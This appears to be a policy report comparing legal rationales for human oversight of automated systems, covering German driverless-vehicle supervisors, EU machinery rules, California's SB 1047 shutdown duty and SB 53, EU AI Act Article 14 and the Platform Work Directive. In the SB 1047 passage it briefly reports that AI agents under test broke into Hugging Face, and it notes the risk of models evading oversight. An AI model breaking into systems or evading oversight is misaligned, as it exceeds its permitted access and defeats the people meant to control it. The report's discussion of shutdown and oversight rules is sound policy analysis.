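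Bitkom, Germany's digital industry association, asks in *Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten* (2026) for a change that would let a legal person, such as a company, act as the technical supervision. A company could then run a control room in shifts without assigning each vehicle to a named individual. Safety depends on whether a competent person responds in time, and a company could ensure that as well as an individual could. The present rule may do more for accountability, because it identifies one person who has to answer for the vehicle.

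### Approval, inspection and blame

A vehicle needs two approvals before it may enter service. The Kraftfahrt-Bundesamt, the federal motor transport authority, approves the vehicle itself after checking the manufacturer's safety concept and operating manual. A second authority, usually a state one, approves the area where the vehicle will drive. The keeper must prove to that authority that someone can deactivate the vehicle there at all times, and the authority must revoke its approval if this is no longer guaranteed.

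The standard for the area is that the vehicle may not endanger life and limb substantially more than ordinary local traffic does. Whether the vehicle meets this standard depends on how well it drives, regardless of how attentive its supervisor is or whether the supervisor ever intervenes.

Checks continue once the vehicle is in service. The keeper has to inspect it every day before it sets out, and more fully every 90 days. The keeper also has to store data whenever the supervisor intervenes and whenever there is an accident or a near miss. Anyone the vehicle injures can demand the data needed to pursue a claim. This gives the affected person a right to evidence, but doesn't entitle her to have a human reconsider anything.

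An injured person can claim against the vehicle's keeper without proving that the supervisor was careless. According to the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, the keeper is liable without fault for harm that the vehicle causes, whereas the supervisor is liable only if she breaches her duties negligently or intentionally. This makes the supervisor less likely to become a "moral crumple zone" for the vehicle's maker.

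There is little experience to show how well these requirements work. By May 2026, manufacturers had not introduced driverless systems in Germany in significant numbers, although many cities were testing them in public transport.

### A supervisor with limited powers

German law also protects people from the supervisor's mistakes. If she orders a manoeuvre that would endanger somebody, the vehicle must not carry it out and must bring itself to a safe stop. But it cannot override her when she deactivates it. Stopping the vehicle by mistake usually causes only a delay, while a wrong order to drive can kill someone.

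Stopping the vehicle does little harm, partly because the law requires it to stop safely. When deactivated, the vehicle must bring itself to rest in as safe a place as possible, and it must do the same if it loses its radio link. In the earlier condition for a worthwhile stop button, this lowers *C*, the loss from shutting down a system that was working properly, so the supervisor can reasonably act on a suspicion. If the stationary vehicle is dangerous, the regulation requires its immediate removal from the road. Otherwise, the supervisor must find out why it stopped and record the reason before it may continue.

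The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) takes a similar approach to machinery, such as self-driving trucks in a warehouse. It applies from January 2027 and replaces a 2006 directive that assumed a driver or operator would be responsible for a machine's movements. It describes a "supervisory function" that lets a person monitor autonomous mobile machinery remotely, though not necessarily all the time, through a device that receives information and alerts and can give limited orders. The supervisor can stop the machine, start it or move it to a safe position, but only while she can see where it is moving and working, directly or on a screen. The machine must not operate when the supervisory function is off.

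These duties fall on the manufacturer, which must build in the function where relevant and ensure that it gives the supervisor a complete and accurate view. The regulation covers the supervisor herself in much less detail. It governs products, so it doesn't prescribe a degree or a number of staff, and her training is mainly a matter for her employer under workplace safety law. EU-OSHA, the EU's workplace safety and health agency, lists several ways to establish that a product complies, from internal production control, where the manufacturer checks its own work, to type-examination, where an outside body examines the design. National market surveillance authorities can then act against unsafe machines.

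A worker in that warehouse may never learn who supervises the trucks around him. He has no right to speak to the supervisor and can't waive her supervision.

### Designing around the operator

Some older American rules take more account of what an operator can realistically do. They draw on human factors engineering, the study of how to design equipment around people's abilities and limits. Crootof and colleagues present rules for railways, nuclear reactors and medical devices as examples of successfully regulating people and machines together.

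The most detailed rules come from the Federal Railroad Administration. They cover, among other things, systems that stop a train automatically to prevent an accident. Designers must allow for an operator's imperfect memory and limited ability to process information. They must give her enough warning before she has to act, and tell her promptly what the system has done and why. They must also keep her from losing track of the situation or relying too much on the machine. The screen may use no more than seven colours, and urgent information belongs in the centre of the operator's field of view.

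The companies also have to log hazards and record their assumptions about human performance, so that they can later compare those assumptions with experience. For example, if a designer assumed that drivers would respond to an alarm within five seconds and they took twelve, the company could see from the record that its safety case relied on a mistaken assumption.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission puts less in its regulations and more in its guidance. Since the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, certain applicants for reactor construction permits have had to submit a control room design that reflects the state of the art in human factors. They must also show that they will set up a programme to improve plant procedures, covering emergency procedures and operator training. The Commission's 563-page guidelines on control room design cover displays, alarms and workstations.

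The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates devices that vary far more than reactors do, as do the people who use them. For certain devices, such as machines that compress a patient's chest during resuscitation, it requires the maker to test whether the intended users can use the device effectively with its design and labelling. The FDA's guidance on interfaces is general. For instance, it advises that they be "logical and intuitive to use". Testing with real users can still show that a nurse presses the wrong button under pressure, even if no rule specifies where the button should go.

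Crootof and colleagues caution that all three examples come from fields where failures often injure or kill people, so the examples may not justify equally expensive rules elsewhere, and that some of the equipment isn't automated. Their account focuses on what the rules require and doesn't estimate how many accidents the rules prevented, so it gives better evidence that such rules are workable than that they are worth their cost.

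### Duties that nobody can waive

| Rules | Who bears the duty | What the human must be able to do | Training, interface and staffing | Test and enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German driverless vehicles | Manufacturer, keeper and supervisor | Deactivate the vehicle and release manoeuvres | Engineering qualification, manufacturer's training, equipped workplace | Approval of vehicle and area, then inspections, by federal and state authorities |
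| EU autonomous machinery | Manufacturer | Stop or start the machine, or move it to safety | Complete view and alerts; no set number of staff | Conformity assessment, then national market surveillance |
| US train control | Designers and railway companies | Understand the system and act in time | Detailed display rules, training, fatigue management | Safety plans and hazard logs, under the Federal Railroad Administration |
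| US nuclear reactors | Applicants for permits | Run the plant and handle emergencies | Control room guidelines and operator training | Review by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission before it grants a permit |
| US medical devices | Manufacturer | Use the device effectively | Design and labelling suited to the intended users | Human factors testing, under the FDA |

Most of these duties apply before anything has gone wrong. Human intervention under the GDPR typically starts when a refused applicant asks for it, but a pedestrian about to be hit has no time to ask. Safety law therefore places these duties on manufacturers and operators, who can decide in advance what the supervisor will see and how the machine will stop.

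Regulators judge compliance largely by how the equipment performs, though the German rules also rely on credentials. An engineering degree shows that the supervisor understands the vehicle, but not that she will make a good decision about a blocked lane at the end of a shift. Vehicle keepers must store data on each intervention and the manoeuvres she approved, which could help an authority assess her decisions, but the provisions on her qualifications don't make her position depend on what the authority finds.

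Safety law has nothing like the GDPR's consent exception, so the affected person can't waive the protection. For example, a passenger in a German driverless vehicle can't release the keeper from its duty to provide supervision, even in exchange for a cheaper ticket.

These are safety duties by both of the tests at the start of the report. A remote supervisor can satisfy the German rule without knowing anything about the pedestrian, and the case for having her would disappear if vehicles proved just as safe without her. The same Act also contains a rule that looks dignitary because it forbids ranking people, although it involves no human supervisor. If a vehicle can't avoid endangering one life or another, its accident-avoidance system may not weigh those lives by personal characteristics. This rule has to be built into the software, since no supervisor could step in at such a moment.

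### Shutting down a frontier model

A general-purpose AI model, such as those behind chatbots and AI agents, is not confined to an approved route, and thousands of copies may be running at once. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to be able to stop them. The bill would initially have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations at a cost of over $100 million.

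Before starting to train such a model, a developer would have had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" promptly. The bill defined this as ending the training of the model and the operation of the model and all its derivatives, as far as the developer controlled them. That limit mattered because a developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can't switch off copies other people have downloaded. Companies that rented out large computing clusters would also have had to be able to cut off the computing resources a customer was using to train or run covered models.

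The developer also had to describe in a written safety protocol when it would carry out a shutdown, and to consider that a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure. A driverless car can usually stop at the roadside without much harm, but stopping a model without notice might itself be dangerous if a hospital or an electricity company depends on it. SB 1047 left developers to weigh this risk, whereas the German rules require engineers to build a safe stop into the vehicle.

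The bill was also vaguer about the human in charge. It didn't require a named person with the authority to order a shutdown, set qualifications for that person or require regular drills. It provided for yearly independent audits from 2026 and would have let the state's attorney general sue developers that broke the rules. An auditor might have asked to see a shutdown rehearsed, but a company could still have had a working switch without anyone on duty who was ready to use it.

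Governor Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it singled out the largest and most expensive models without considering whether a system was deployed in a high-risk environment, involved critical decisions or used sensitive data. He had a point about size, because smaller models can also be dangerous, but his other criteria suit systems already in use. A model can do damage while its developer is still testing it, without making a critical decision about anyone. In July 2026, AI agents OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, as the evaluation organisation METR reported the following month. The break-in involved no decision about a person, so nobody could have invoked a right to human review.

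The main frontier-AI laws in force in 2026 don't expressly require a shutdown capability. The EU AI Act obliges providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the models against attack and report serious incidents. It requires a stop function for high-risk systems, but not for those models as such. The European Commission can respond to a danger by asking a provider to withdraw a model from the market, but this may happen long after an operator would have needed to stop the system. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers of very large systems to manage risks and to monitor and respond to safety incidents, but doesn't prescribe a shutdown. New York's RAISE Act takes effect only in 2027.

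California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, came out of the debate over SB 1047 and dropped that bill's shutdown duty. The largest developers must publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they respond to critical safety incidents and how they manage the risk that a model they use internally will evade oversight. They must also report critical incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. They must follow their published framework, and the attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a violation. The law doesn't require developers to promise that trained staff can shut a model down within minutes, but California can enforce such a promise if a developer includes it in its framework.

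## Which rationale does the EU AI Act's oversight rule follow?

Article 14 of the EU AI Act applies the same oversight rule to the bank's credit scoring and the power grid's software. The European Commission's consolidated text shows that the July 2026 amendments to the Act left the article's wording unchanged. Most of the article's duties fall on the provider, the company that develops the system, which may never deal with anyone the system affects.

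The Act requires providers to design for effective oversight in order to reduce risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, "in particular where such risks persist" despite its other requirements, such as those on data quality and accuracy. This fits the safety rationale, because the overseer is there to address the risks that good engineering leaves. Under the dignitary rationale, the bank would owe the loan applicant a human's attention for its own sake, however little risk remained.

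The amount of oversight also depends on the system's risks, its autonomy and the context of use. The provider can build the measures into the system or specify measures for the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. The table applies the report's two tests to each element of the article.

| Element of Article 14 | Would its purpose lapse if the system did as well without an overseer? | Could someone fulfil it without looking at individual cases? | Rationale |
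|---|---|---|---|
| Design for effective oversight | Yes | Yes | Safety |
| Reducing risks to health, safety or fundamental rights | Yes, unless machine judgment is itself the harm | Yes | Mostly safety |
| Oversight in proportion to risk | Yes | Yes | Safety |
| Understanding and monitoring the system | Yes | Yes | Safety |
| Awareness of automation bias | Yes | Partly | Mostly safety |
| Interpreting the output | Yes | No | Safety |
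| Disregarding or overriding the output | Not entirely | No | Either |
| Stopping the system | Yes | Yes | Safety |
| Two people confirming a biometric match | Yes | No | Safety |

The power to override comes closest to serving dignity. A loan officer who may disregard the score can discount the debts that an applicant's ex-husband left her. But the article provides this power to reduce risk, and the officer doesn't have to consider using it even if the applicant asks.

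The stop button has no such second use. The article requires a way to halt the system "in a safe state", as the German rules do for driverless vehicles. Recital 73 (reproduced in DATUREX's *Recital 73*) adds that, where appropriate, the system should have built-in limits it can't override and should respond to its human operator. An operator needs those properties to control any machine, whether or not it makes decisions about people.

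### The one bias in the article

Providers must enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe this is the first rule of EU law to name a cognitive bias. They found little in the Act's history to explain why it names only this one. In an earlier opinion, the European Parliament had warned that people might come to trust AI more than their own judgement. It called this a security risk and asked for safety by design and proper training. This limited evidence points to the safety rationale.

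A law meant only to reduce errors would also address too little trust in AI, as when the recruiters and bankers ignored their models' good recommendations. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that by addressing only too much trust, the Act may put human autonomy ahead of accuracy, even if this means accepting some human mistakes.

That would be a reason for oversight other than safety, but it isn't quite the dignitary rationale, because the autonomy belongs to the people in charge of the system. An overseer who wrongly overturns an approval has exercised her judgment at the expense of the applicant, who loses the loan. Laux and Ruschemeier acknowledge that such overcorrection can violate the rights of the person concerned, and that the rule may encourage providers to design systems that push overseers to overcorrect. It is at least as likely that the drafters had heard more about automation bias.

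The duty falls on the provider, which controls only some of the causes of automation bias. A provider can redesign the screen or put a warning in the manual, but tiredness, workload and time pressure arise in the deployer's workplace. Laux and Ruschemeier fear that providers will treat the duty as only an obligation to notify. They argue that deployers should share the duty to the extent that they control the causes, and that both should have to make the bias less likely, because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective.

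### Two people for one face

Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, which recognises people at a distance, for example by matching faces in a crowd against a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it.

One attentive person would be enough to ensure that a machine alone didn't judge the suspect. The second person is there to catch mistakes, and recital 73 justifies the rule by the serious consequences of an incorrect match. If each checker misses 30% of false matches and they err independently, 9% get past both. If they share the same weaknesses, and the second misses 80% of the false matches that the first missed, 24% get past both. The word "separately" is therefore important, though the same blurred photograph can still mislead two people who work apart.

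Requiring both people to agree means more true matches are rejected. If each independently rejects 5% of true matches by mistake, the pair rejects nearly 10%. This trade-off fits the rule's purpose, which is to prevent action on a wrong match rather than to avoid missing a right one.

The two-person check doesn't apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. A false match in these fields can lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry, so the exception removes the second checker where an error may do the most harm. The exception is hard to defend on either dignitary or safety grounds, unless waiting for a second check is dangerous, as it might be in a search for an armed man.

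A different provision, in the European Commission's *Article 26*, gives the suspect more protection. It covers searches of recorded footage for someone suspected or convicted of a crime, and it bars the police from taking any decision with an adverse legal effect on a person based solely on the system's output. The police must also get authorisation, within 48 hours at the latest, from a court or from an administrative authority whose decisions a court can review, unless they are first identifying a potential suspect from objective facts linked to the offence. The ban on relying solely on the output has no exception for disproportionate effort and applies however accurate the system is. It closely resembles Article 22 of the GDPR and is the nearest thing to a dignitary rule in the Act's provisions on overseers, although a fear of false matches would also explain it.

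### What the bank must do, and what the applicant can ask for

The rest of Article 26 covers the deployer's ordinary duties. A bank must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A human reviewer under the GDPR needs much the same, but the overseer's authority has a different purpose. The bank can decide how to organise its staff to carry out the provider's oversight measures, and the article doesn't set the number of overseers or limit how many files each may handle.

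The bank must also monitor the system. If it has reason to think that normal use may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights in the way the Act defines, it must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities. Complying with the internal governance rules in financial services law counts as fulfilling the monitoring duty.

Suppose the bank discovers in June that since January its system has been refusing women twice as often as equally creditworthy men. If this meets the Act's definition of a risk, the bank must stop using the system. But Article 26 doesn't require the bank to reopen the earlier refusals. Those women would have to rely on other laws, such as the GDPR or anti-discrimination rules.

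Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025), in *Better together?*, object to how the Act divides this work. The provider chooses the oversight measures, though it may know little about where the system will run. The deployer knows the setting but mostly carries out the provider's choices, and the overseer may be blamed for the failings of both. The Act requires providers to collect information once a system is on the market, but Corrêa and colleagues think providers and deployers should start talking before the system is first used.

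The bank must tell the applicant that it is using a high-risk system to make or assist a decision about her. If she has grounds to think that someone has broken the Act, she can also complain to a market surveillance authority, the kind of public body that polices unsafe products. Under the complaints provision, quoted in Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties*, any person or company can complain, whether or not they are affected, and the authority takes complaints into account in its surveillance work. A complaint therefore works much like a report of a faulty product. It may lead to an inspection, but it doesn't oblige anyone to look at her application again.

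Her third right is to an explanation. *Article 86* (European Commission), one of the Act's rules on remedies, lets a person obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies when the deployer based the decision on the output of a system in one of the uses listed in Annex III, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She doesn't have to prove the harm or show that the decision was wrong.

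The right to an explanation in Article 86 is dignitary, because it would be just as useful to the bank's customer if the system were more accurate than any loan officer, and only an explanation of her own case can satisfy it. Article 86 leaves out the Annex III entry on critical infrastructure, so she can use it to demand an explanation of her credit score, but nobody can use it to demand an explanation of decisions made by the grid operator's load-shifting software.

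The right to an explanation in Article 86 applies only to the extent that other EU law doesn't already provide it. The GDPR already entitles people to an explanation of solely automated decisions, so Article 86 matters mainly where a human played a real part. An essay published by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, therefore predicts that it will remain secondary to the GDPR's right. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, which campaigned for the right, is more hopeful in *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026). It says that explanations must enable people to challenge AI decisions effectively. Article 86 itself contains no right to challenge a decision, so a consumer would have to take her explanation to a court or an authority under some other law.

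These provisions let the applicant learn that the system exists, find out how the bank used it and report a breach, but none lets her require the overseer to consider her case. When the Act was still a proposal, Solicitors Journal noted that the GDPR empowers individuals to act against automated decisions that harm them, whereas Article 14 requires companies to take measures against risk.

### Dignity as a risk to be reduced

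Dignity appears in the Act's account of oversight. Recital 27, quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, recalls seven principles from ethics guidelines that an expert group wrote for the Commission in 2019. The first, human agency and oversight, means that AI should be a tool that "respects human dignity and personal autonomy" and that people can control. Neither the principles nor the recital is binding. Corrêa and colleagues observe that the Act doesn't expressly make human autonomy an aim of oversight. Article 14 covers dignity only as one of the "fundamental rights" it refers to.

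The Act thus protects dignity by treating it as something at risk, alongside health and safety. Laux and Ruschemeier see a basic mismatch in this approach. Fundamental rights law is meant to protect each individual as much as possible, and permits an interference only if it is proportionate. Product safety law treats harm as measurable and compares it with an acceptable level of risk. Suppose a bank's system wrongly refuses 200 people a month because of their ethnic origin, and its overseers reduce this to 50. A product regulator could reasonably call that a 75% reduction in risk, but each of the 50 people still refused has suffered discrimination and has the same grievance as if all 200 had been refused.

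It is sometimes reasonable to treat a right as a risk to be reduced. Governments protect the right to life largely through speed limits and building codes, which reduce deaths without eliminating them, and few people think this disrespects those who still die. This approach suits rights that an AI system violates only in some cases, and through its results. An overseer who reduces discrimination or wrongful arrests protects rights in the most practical way available to her.

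The Act's oversight rule doesn't suit a right that concerns how a decision is made. If judgment by a machine is itself degrading, as the strong form of the dignitary rationale holds, then every automated refusal is a violation, and an overseer who watches a dashboard doesn't reduce the number of violations. On the weak form, the applicant lacks a hearing, which the overseer could give her but the Act doesn't require. *Human oversight of AI systems*, published on the Polish legal site In Principle, describes a system that decides employees' salary increases. Its overseer checks that the results as a whole keep to a defined level of parity, without examining any individual decision. That may be a sensible way to prevent unequal pay, but it doesn't help an employee who wants someone to hear why her year went badly.

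Even for discrimination, it can be unclear what counts as a violation. Laux and Ruschemeier borrow an example in which the provider of a recruitment tool says that any group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the most successful group's. Ten men and ten women apply, and the tool selects four men and three women. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, so the result is unfair by the provider's measure, though selecting one more woman would have made the rates equal. The employer may look at the candidates and conclude that the result was fair. EU discrimination law has relied more on context than on statistics, and the overseer would have to follow the law rather than the provider's threshold. She therefore can't rely on the number in the manual the way an engineer could rely on a maximum safe temperature.

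### Product law or rights law?

Scholars disagree about what kind of law the Act is, and this affects how they read Article 14. On one reading, it is product safety law that protects a wider range of interests. Laux and Ruschemeier base their account of how product law works on a 2023 working paper by Marco Almada and Nicolas Petit, whose title raises the question of whether the Act is a "medley" of product safety and fundamental rights. Laux and Ruschemeier also trace the Act's focus on providers to product safety law, under which the manufacturer is responsible for the product. Fazlioglu, in *EU AI Act*, a guide for privacy professionals, likewise calls the Act a product safety regulation with "a concern for individual rights", while the GDPR protects such rights directly.

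The other reading starts from the Act's purpose, which under Article 1 includes a high level of protection for fundamental rights. Many of the uses listed in Annex III, such as education, credit and asylum, are there because they affect people's rights. Some deployers must also assess a system's effects on fundamental rights before they first use it. Corrêa and colleagues argue that because Article 14 requires oversight to reduce risks to fundamental rights, overseers must work against discrimination and need to know about the people and places the system affects.

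Corrêa and colleagues also look for empathy in Article 14. One of their examples is a pupil who keeps failing tests. A teacher who talks to him may learn that he has a learning disability or looks after his siblings, and can then give him more time. This is the argument from individual justice again, and a human overseer with the power to override a grading system could act on it. But the example depends on the conversation, which Article 14 doesn't require. Corrêa and colleagues conclude that the Act only partly achieves the aims they set out. They count five mentions of fairness in its 144 pages and find no definition of it in the binding text.

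The rights reading explains why the Act covers credit scoring at all, since a wrong score doesn't physically injure anyone. The product reading better explains why the Act responds by regulating design, documentation, testing and inspection. The product reading also fits Article 14 better, because the drafters added rights to the list of things that oversight should protect but kept the overseer's job much as it would be for a machine. Someone who believes that the Act protects rights can welcome Article 14 as a broad safety rule, but it gives little support to the claim that people are owed human involvement in decisions about them.

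### Why good oversight may still be an automated decision

A bank that complies with Article 14 may not satisfy Article 22 of the GDPR. The EU's data protection authorities said in a 2021 joint opinion on the draft Act that qualified human oversight could ensure respect for the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision. Laux and Ruschemeier disagree, at least after *SCHUFA*, in which the Court of Justice treated a credit score as a decision because lenders drew strongly on it.

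Their argument is that the two laws apply to different things. Article 14 and the deployer's duties concern how the provider designs the system and how the deployer arranges its oversight. In *SCHUFA*, the Court considered the whole process by which someone got or didn't get a loan. A bank can buy a well-designed system, train its officers, warn them about automation bias and give them full power to override. If they still follow the score almost every time, the decision may count as solely automated. (They doubt that SCHUFA's own scoring system is an AI system under the Act, but the reasoning would apply to one that is.)

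The gap is even wider when the overseer is corrective, meaning that she can intervene in a process that runs without her. Suppose the bank's system decides 20,000 applications a month. Three trained overseers watch the refusal rates, study 200 files and can halt the system at any time. This might satisfy Article 14. But software alone decided the other 19,800 applications, which Article 22 restricts, so the bank would need one of that article's exceptions.

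Conversely, a bank's officers may consider every loan file carefully, so that no decision is solely automated, while using a system that nobody can interpret or shut down. The system's provider would then have broken Article 14, even though the applicant had received a hearing.

Human involvement can even take a system outside the Act's oversight rule. A system in one of the listed uses isn't high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm. One of the alternative conditions for this exemption concerns tools that aren't meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review. The provider judges whether the exemption applies. Laux and Ruschemeier object that a tool meant only to support a person's decision may in practice determine it because of automation bias, and that Article 14's warning about that bias doesn't apply to systems that aren't high-risk. The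 exemption doesn't cover systems that profile people, so the oversight rule still applies to credit scoring.

Johann Laux, who co-wrote that analysis, has also argued that Article 14 may still protect people better. Article 22, as worded, is satisfied if a human took part in the decision. Baum and Laux point out that a clerk who approves everything would meet that requirement, whereas Article 14 requires effective oversight.

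Baum and Laux compare Article 14 with the wording of Article 22, which regulators and courts have since interpreted more strictly. A clerk who approves everything wouldn't satisfy the Amsterdam Court of Appeal. More importantly, their overseer is there to reduce risk, so "better protection" here means fewer or smaller harms. The three overseers with their charts may well prevent more wrongful refusals than a hundred hurried officers would, but none of the three will consider what the applicant has to say about her ex-husband's debts.

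A bank could meet both laws by dividing the work. Baum and Laux recommend layers of oversight in which different people check individual decisions, overall patterns and legal compliance. They propose this mainly because an officer who helps to make decisions isn't well placed to criticise the process. Dividing the work would also let one person listen to applicants while another looks for faults that can't be seen in any single file. Levitina (2024) finds in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* that both laws contain too little on the quality of oversight and the overseers' place in an organisation, so a bank would have to work out much of this for itself.

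### How to test an overseer

An inspector can easily check whether a system has a stop button, but it is much harder to check whether someone would press it in time. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes two approaches.

An auditor could use a checklist to confirm that the overseer has been told about automation bias and trained on the system's limits, and that there is a stop button. Checklists cost little and are familiar from other product rules, but a bank could pass every check while its overseers catch almost none of the system's errors. Checklists can also grow without end, since items could be added on the overseer's skills, shifts and length of tasks.

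The alternative is an experiment in which overseers monitor the system for a set period while researchers record whether they notice bad outputs, intervene when necessary and override the right ones. This would measure what Article 14 is supposed to achieve, but it requires psychologists or other specialists, and the results from one workplace may not hold in another. It is also unclear how often to repeat the test as the software and staff change.

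A tester needs roughly 100 errors to estimate, to within about ten percentage points, what share of a system's errors the overseers catch. If the system is wrong 2% of the time, the overseers have to review about 5,000 ordinary files to encounter that many, which takes 1,250 hours at fifteen minutes a file. Mixing 100 files with planted errors into 400 sound ones reduces this to 125 hours. But people who see an error in every fifth file will probably be more alert than people who see one in every fifty, so the shorter test may overestimate the share of errors they catch in ordinary work.

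Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two methods, for instance by running an experiment only when a checklist gives no clear answer. They warn that without concrete standards almost any arrangement could pass as compliant, because a company can always explain afterwards why its approach was the best available. Small firms without a compliance department would suffer most from the uncertainty.

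Proving a breach after the event is no easier. A provider that fails to enable overseers to be aware of automation bias can face a substantial fine, but awareness is a state of mind. Laux and Ruschemeier explain that one bad decision rarely shows that an overseer was biased, because psychologists need many decisions to establish a pattern, and that re-enacting the work as an experiment would cost too much. They expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could study the system's records. Time stamps showing that an overseer approved forty files in ten minutes would be quite persuasive.

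These methods all detect errors and failures to correct them. None would show whether an overseer had listened to anybody. That is reasonable enough for a safety rule, but it means an excellent result would not show how a bank treats its applicants.

### A standard in draft and a later start

The details are supposed to come from a harmonised standard, a technical document that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Once the Commission has published the reference to a standard, a provider that follows it is legally presumed to meet the requirement. In May 2023, the Commission asked two of these bodies, CEN and CENELEC, for standards on the AI Act. In 2025, according to Langer and colleagues, they were still developing a "trustworthiness framework" that would cover oversight, while the international standards organisations worked on separate guidance, ISO/IEC 42105.

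Laux and Ruschemeier want the European standard to refer to the current state of research on how people work with AI, including biases other than automation bias, so that companies would have to keep up with new findings. They think testing each oversight arrangement by experiment could be the "gold standard", but doubt that the EU will demand anything so expensive for every high-risk system. They think a checklist approved by psychologists is more likely. They also caution that industry may capture the drafting, which would matter because the standard could determine in practice how little oversight is enough.

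The European Commission had expected most of the rules on high-risk systems to apply from 2 August 2026 or 2 August 2027, but it proposed a delay, partly because of the missing standards. The amending law, which Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) identifies as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of 8 July 2026, postponed the duties of both providers and deployers. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, these duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to Annex III uses, including the bank and the power grid, and from 2 August 2028 to regulated products, such as machines and medical devices. The delay is sixteen months for the first group and a year for the second. The woman refused a loan by software has rights under the GDPR, but until December 2027 Article 14 doesn't require the provider to build a scoring system that a person can stop.

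## How do laws on work, health care and consumer decisions combine the two rationales?

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), known as the Platform Work Directive, covers people who find work through apps such as Uber and Deliveroo. Software on these platforms assigns jobs, sets pay and can lock people out of their accounts. The Directive treats the two kinds of human involvement in separate articles, "human oversight" in Article 10 and "human review" in Article 11.

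The Directive draws on both legal traditions behind human oversight. The EU adopted it partly under its power to improve working conditions and partly under its power to protect personal data, and recital 16 calls the two aims "inseparably linked". Recital 2 cites every worker's right to working conditions that respect "health, safety and dignity".

### An evaluation every two years

Article 10 requires platforms to oversee their automated systems. They must evaluate, at least every two years and together with workers' representatives, how the systems' decisions affect the platforms' workers. Platforms need enough staff for this, with the competence, training and authority to override automated decisions. They may not dismiss or discipline these staff for doing so, which removes one reason staff might hesitate to override a decision.

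Suppose the evaluators find that the software is three times as likely to suspend couriers over the age of fifty as younger couriers with the same ratings. If this amounts to a high risk of discrimination, the platform must take steps to avoid such decisions, and may have to change the system or stop using it. This is a safety duty because the evaluators can discover the problem in the totals without speaking to any courier.

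With two years between evaluations, a fault could go unnoticed for a long time. MIDAS, the Michigan fraud detection system, ran without human backup for about 22 months, so all of its unreviewed findings could have fallen between two evaluations. The platform must also oversee its systems between evaluations, but the Directive doesn't specify how often.

Recital 47 gives a somewhat different reason for this article. It mentions that electronic monitoring can be intrusive and that workers might have no direct contact with a human manager, and concludes that platforms should "therefore" ensure human oversight. But the evaluation may never involve a particular courier, so it does little for one who has no manager to talk to.

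### A human being must end the contract

Under the last paragraph of Article 10, only a human being may decide to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's contract or account, or make any other decision that harms the worker as much. Software may still recommend a suspension, but the suspension can't take effect until a person has decided on it. The evaluators, by contrast, can override decisions that software has already made.

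The rule has no exception for accurate systems. It also does not require the person who decides to be competent, although the same article requires competence of the evaluators. A lawmaker who mainly feared wrongful suspensions would have cared whether the decision-maker was competent. The dignitary rationale explains both features better, because it holds that the platform owes the courier a decision by a person, even one who judges fraud no better than the software.

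This reading isn't certain. Recital 48 justifies the rule by the "serious impact" of these decisions, which is also a good reason to guard against mistakes. The rule may also be meant to ensure accountability, because it lets a dismissed courier identify the person who dismissed her.

The GDPR lets people consent to a solely automated decision, but this rule has no consent exception. According to Recital 39, platform workers often can't refuse consent without harming their position, so platforms shouldn't rely on it when they process personal data. The same reasoning applies here, because a courier who has to tick a box to get work hasn't freely consented. This may explain the missing exception, which could otherwise suggest a safety rule, since people usually can't waive those.

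The Directive requires only that "a human being" take the decision and doesn't define how much thought that person must give it. A manager who approves 300 suspensions in an afternoon has arguably taken each decision. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal refused to accept largely symbolic review when Uber deactivated its drivers' accounts, and other courts may apply the same approach to the Directive.

### The courier's right to reasons and a reply

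Article 11 gives rights to the individual worker. Suppose a platform suspends a courier on 1 March because its software flagged her deliveries as fake. The platform must give her written reasons by that day. She can also get an explanation and discuss the facts with a contact person, who must have the competence, training and authority for the role. If she requests a review on 11 March, the platform has until 25 March to send her a precise, substantiated written reply. If the suspension infringed her rights, the platform must reverse the suspension or, if that isn't possible, compensate her.

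The Directive gives the platform two weeks from "the adoption of the decision" to reverse the suspension, which on its face means by 15 March, ten days before the platform has to reply. If the platform found on 25 March that the suspension was unlawful, it would presumably still have to correct it, but the national laws implementing the Directive could usefully make this clear.

These rights apply to decisions that software "supported" as well as those it made, so a platform can't avoid them by adding a human to the process, as it can with Article 22 of the GDPR. Their rationale is mainly dignitary, because a courier who loses her work needs to know why and be able to respond, even if the software is rarely wrong.

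Despite the article's heading, its paragraph on review doesn't explicitly require a human reviewer. The contact person is clearly human, and recital 54 mentions "human monitoring and review", so a court would probably require a human reviewer too. If it didn't, a platform could have software read the courier's objections and write the reply. Defenders of the weak form could accept that only if the software was able to consider her argument and change the result.

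Article 11 also contains a safety duty. When a decision has infringed a worker's rights, the platform must take steps to avoid similar decisions, which can include changing the system or no longer using it. A courier's complaint about a faulty location signal could therefore protect many other couriers.

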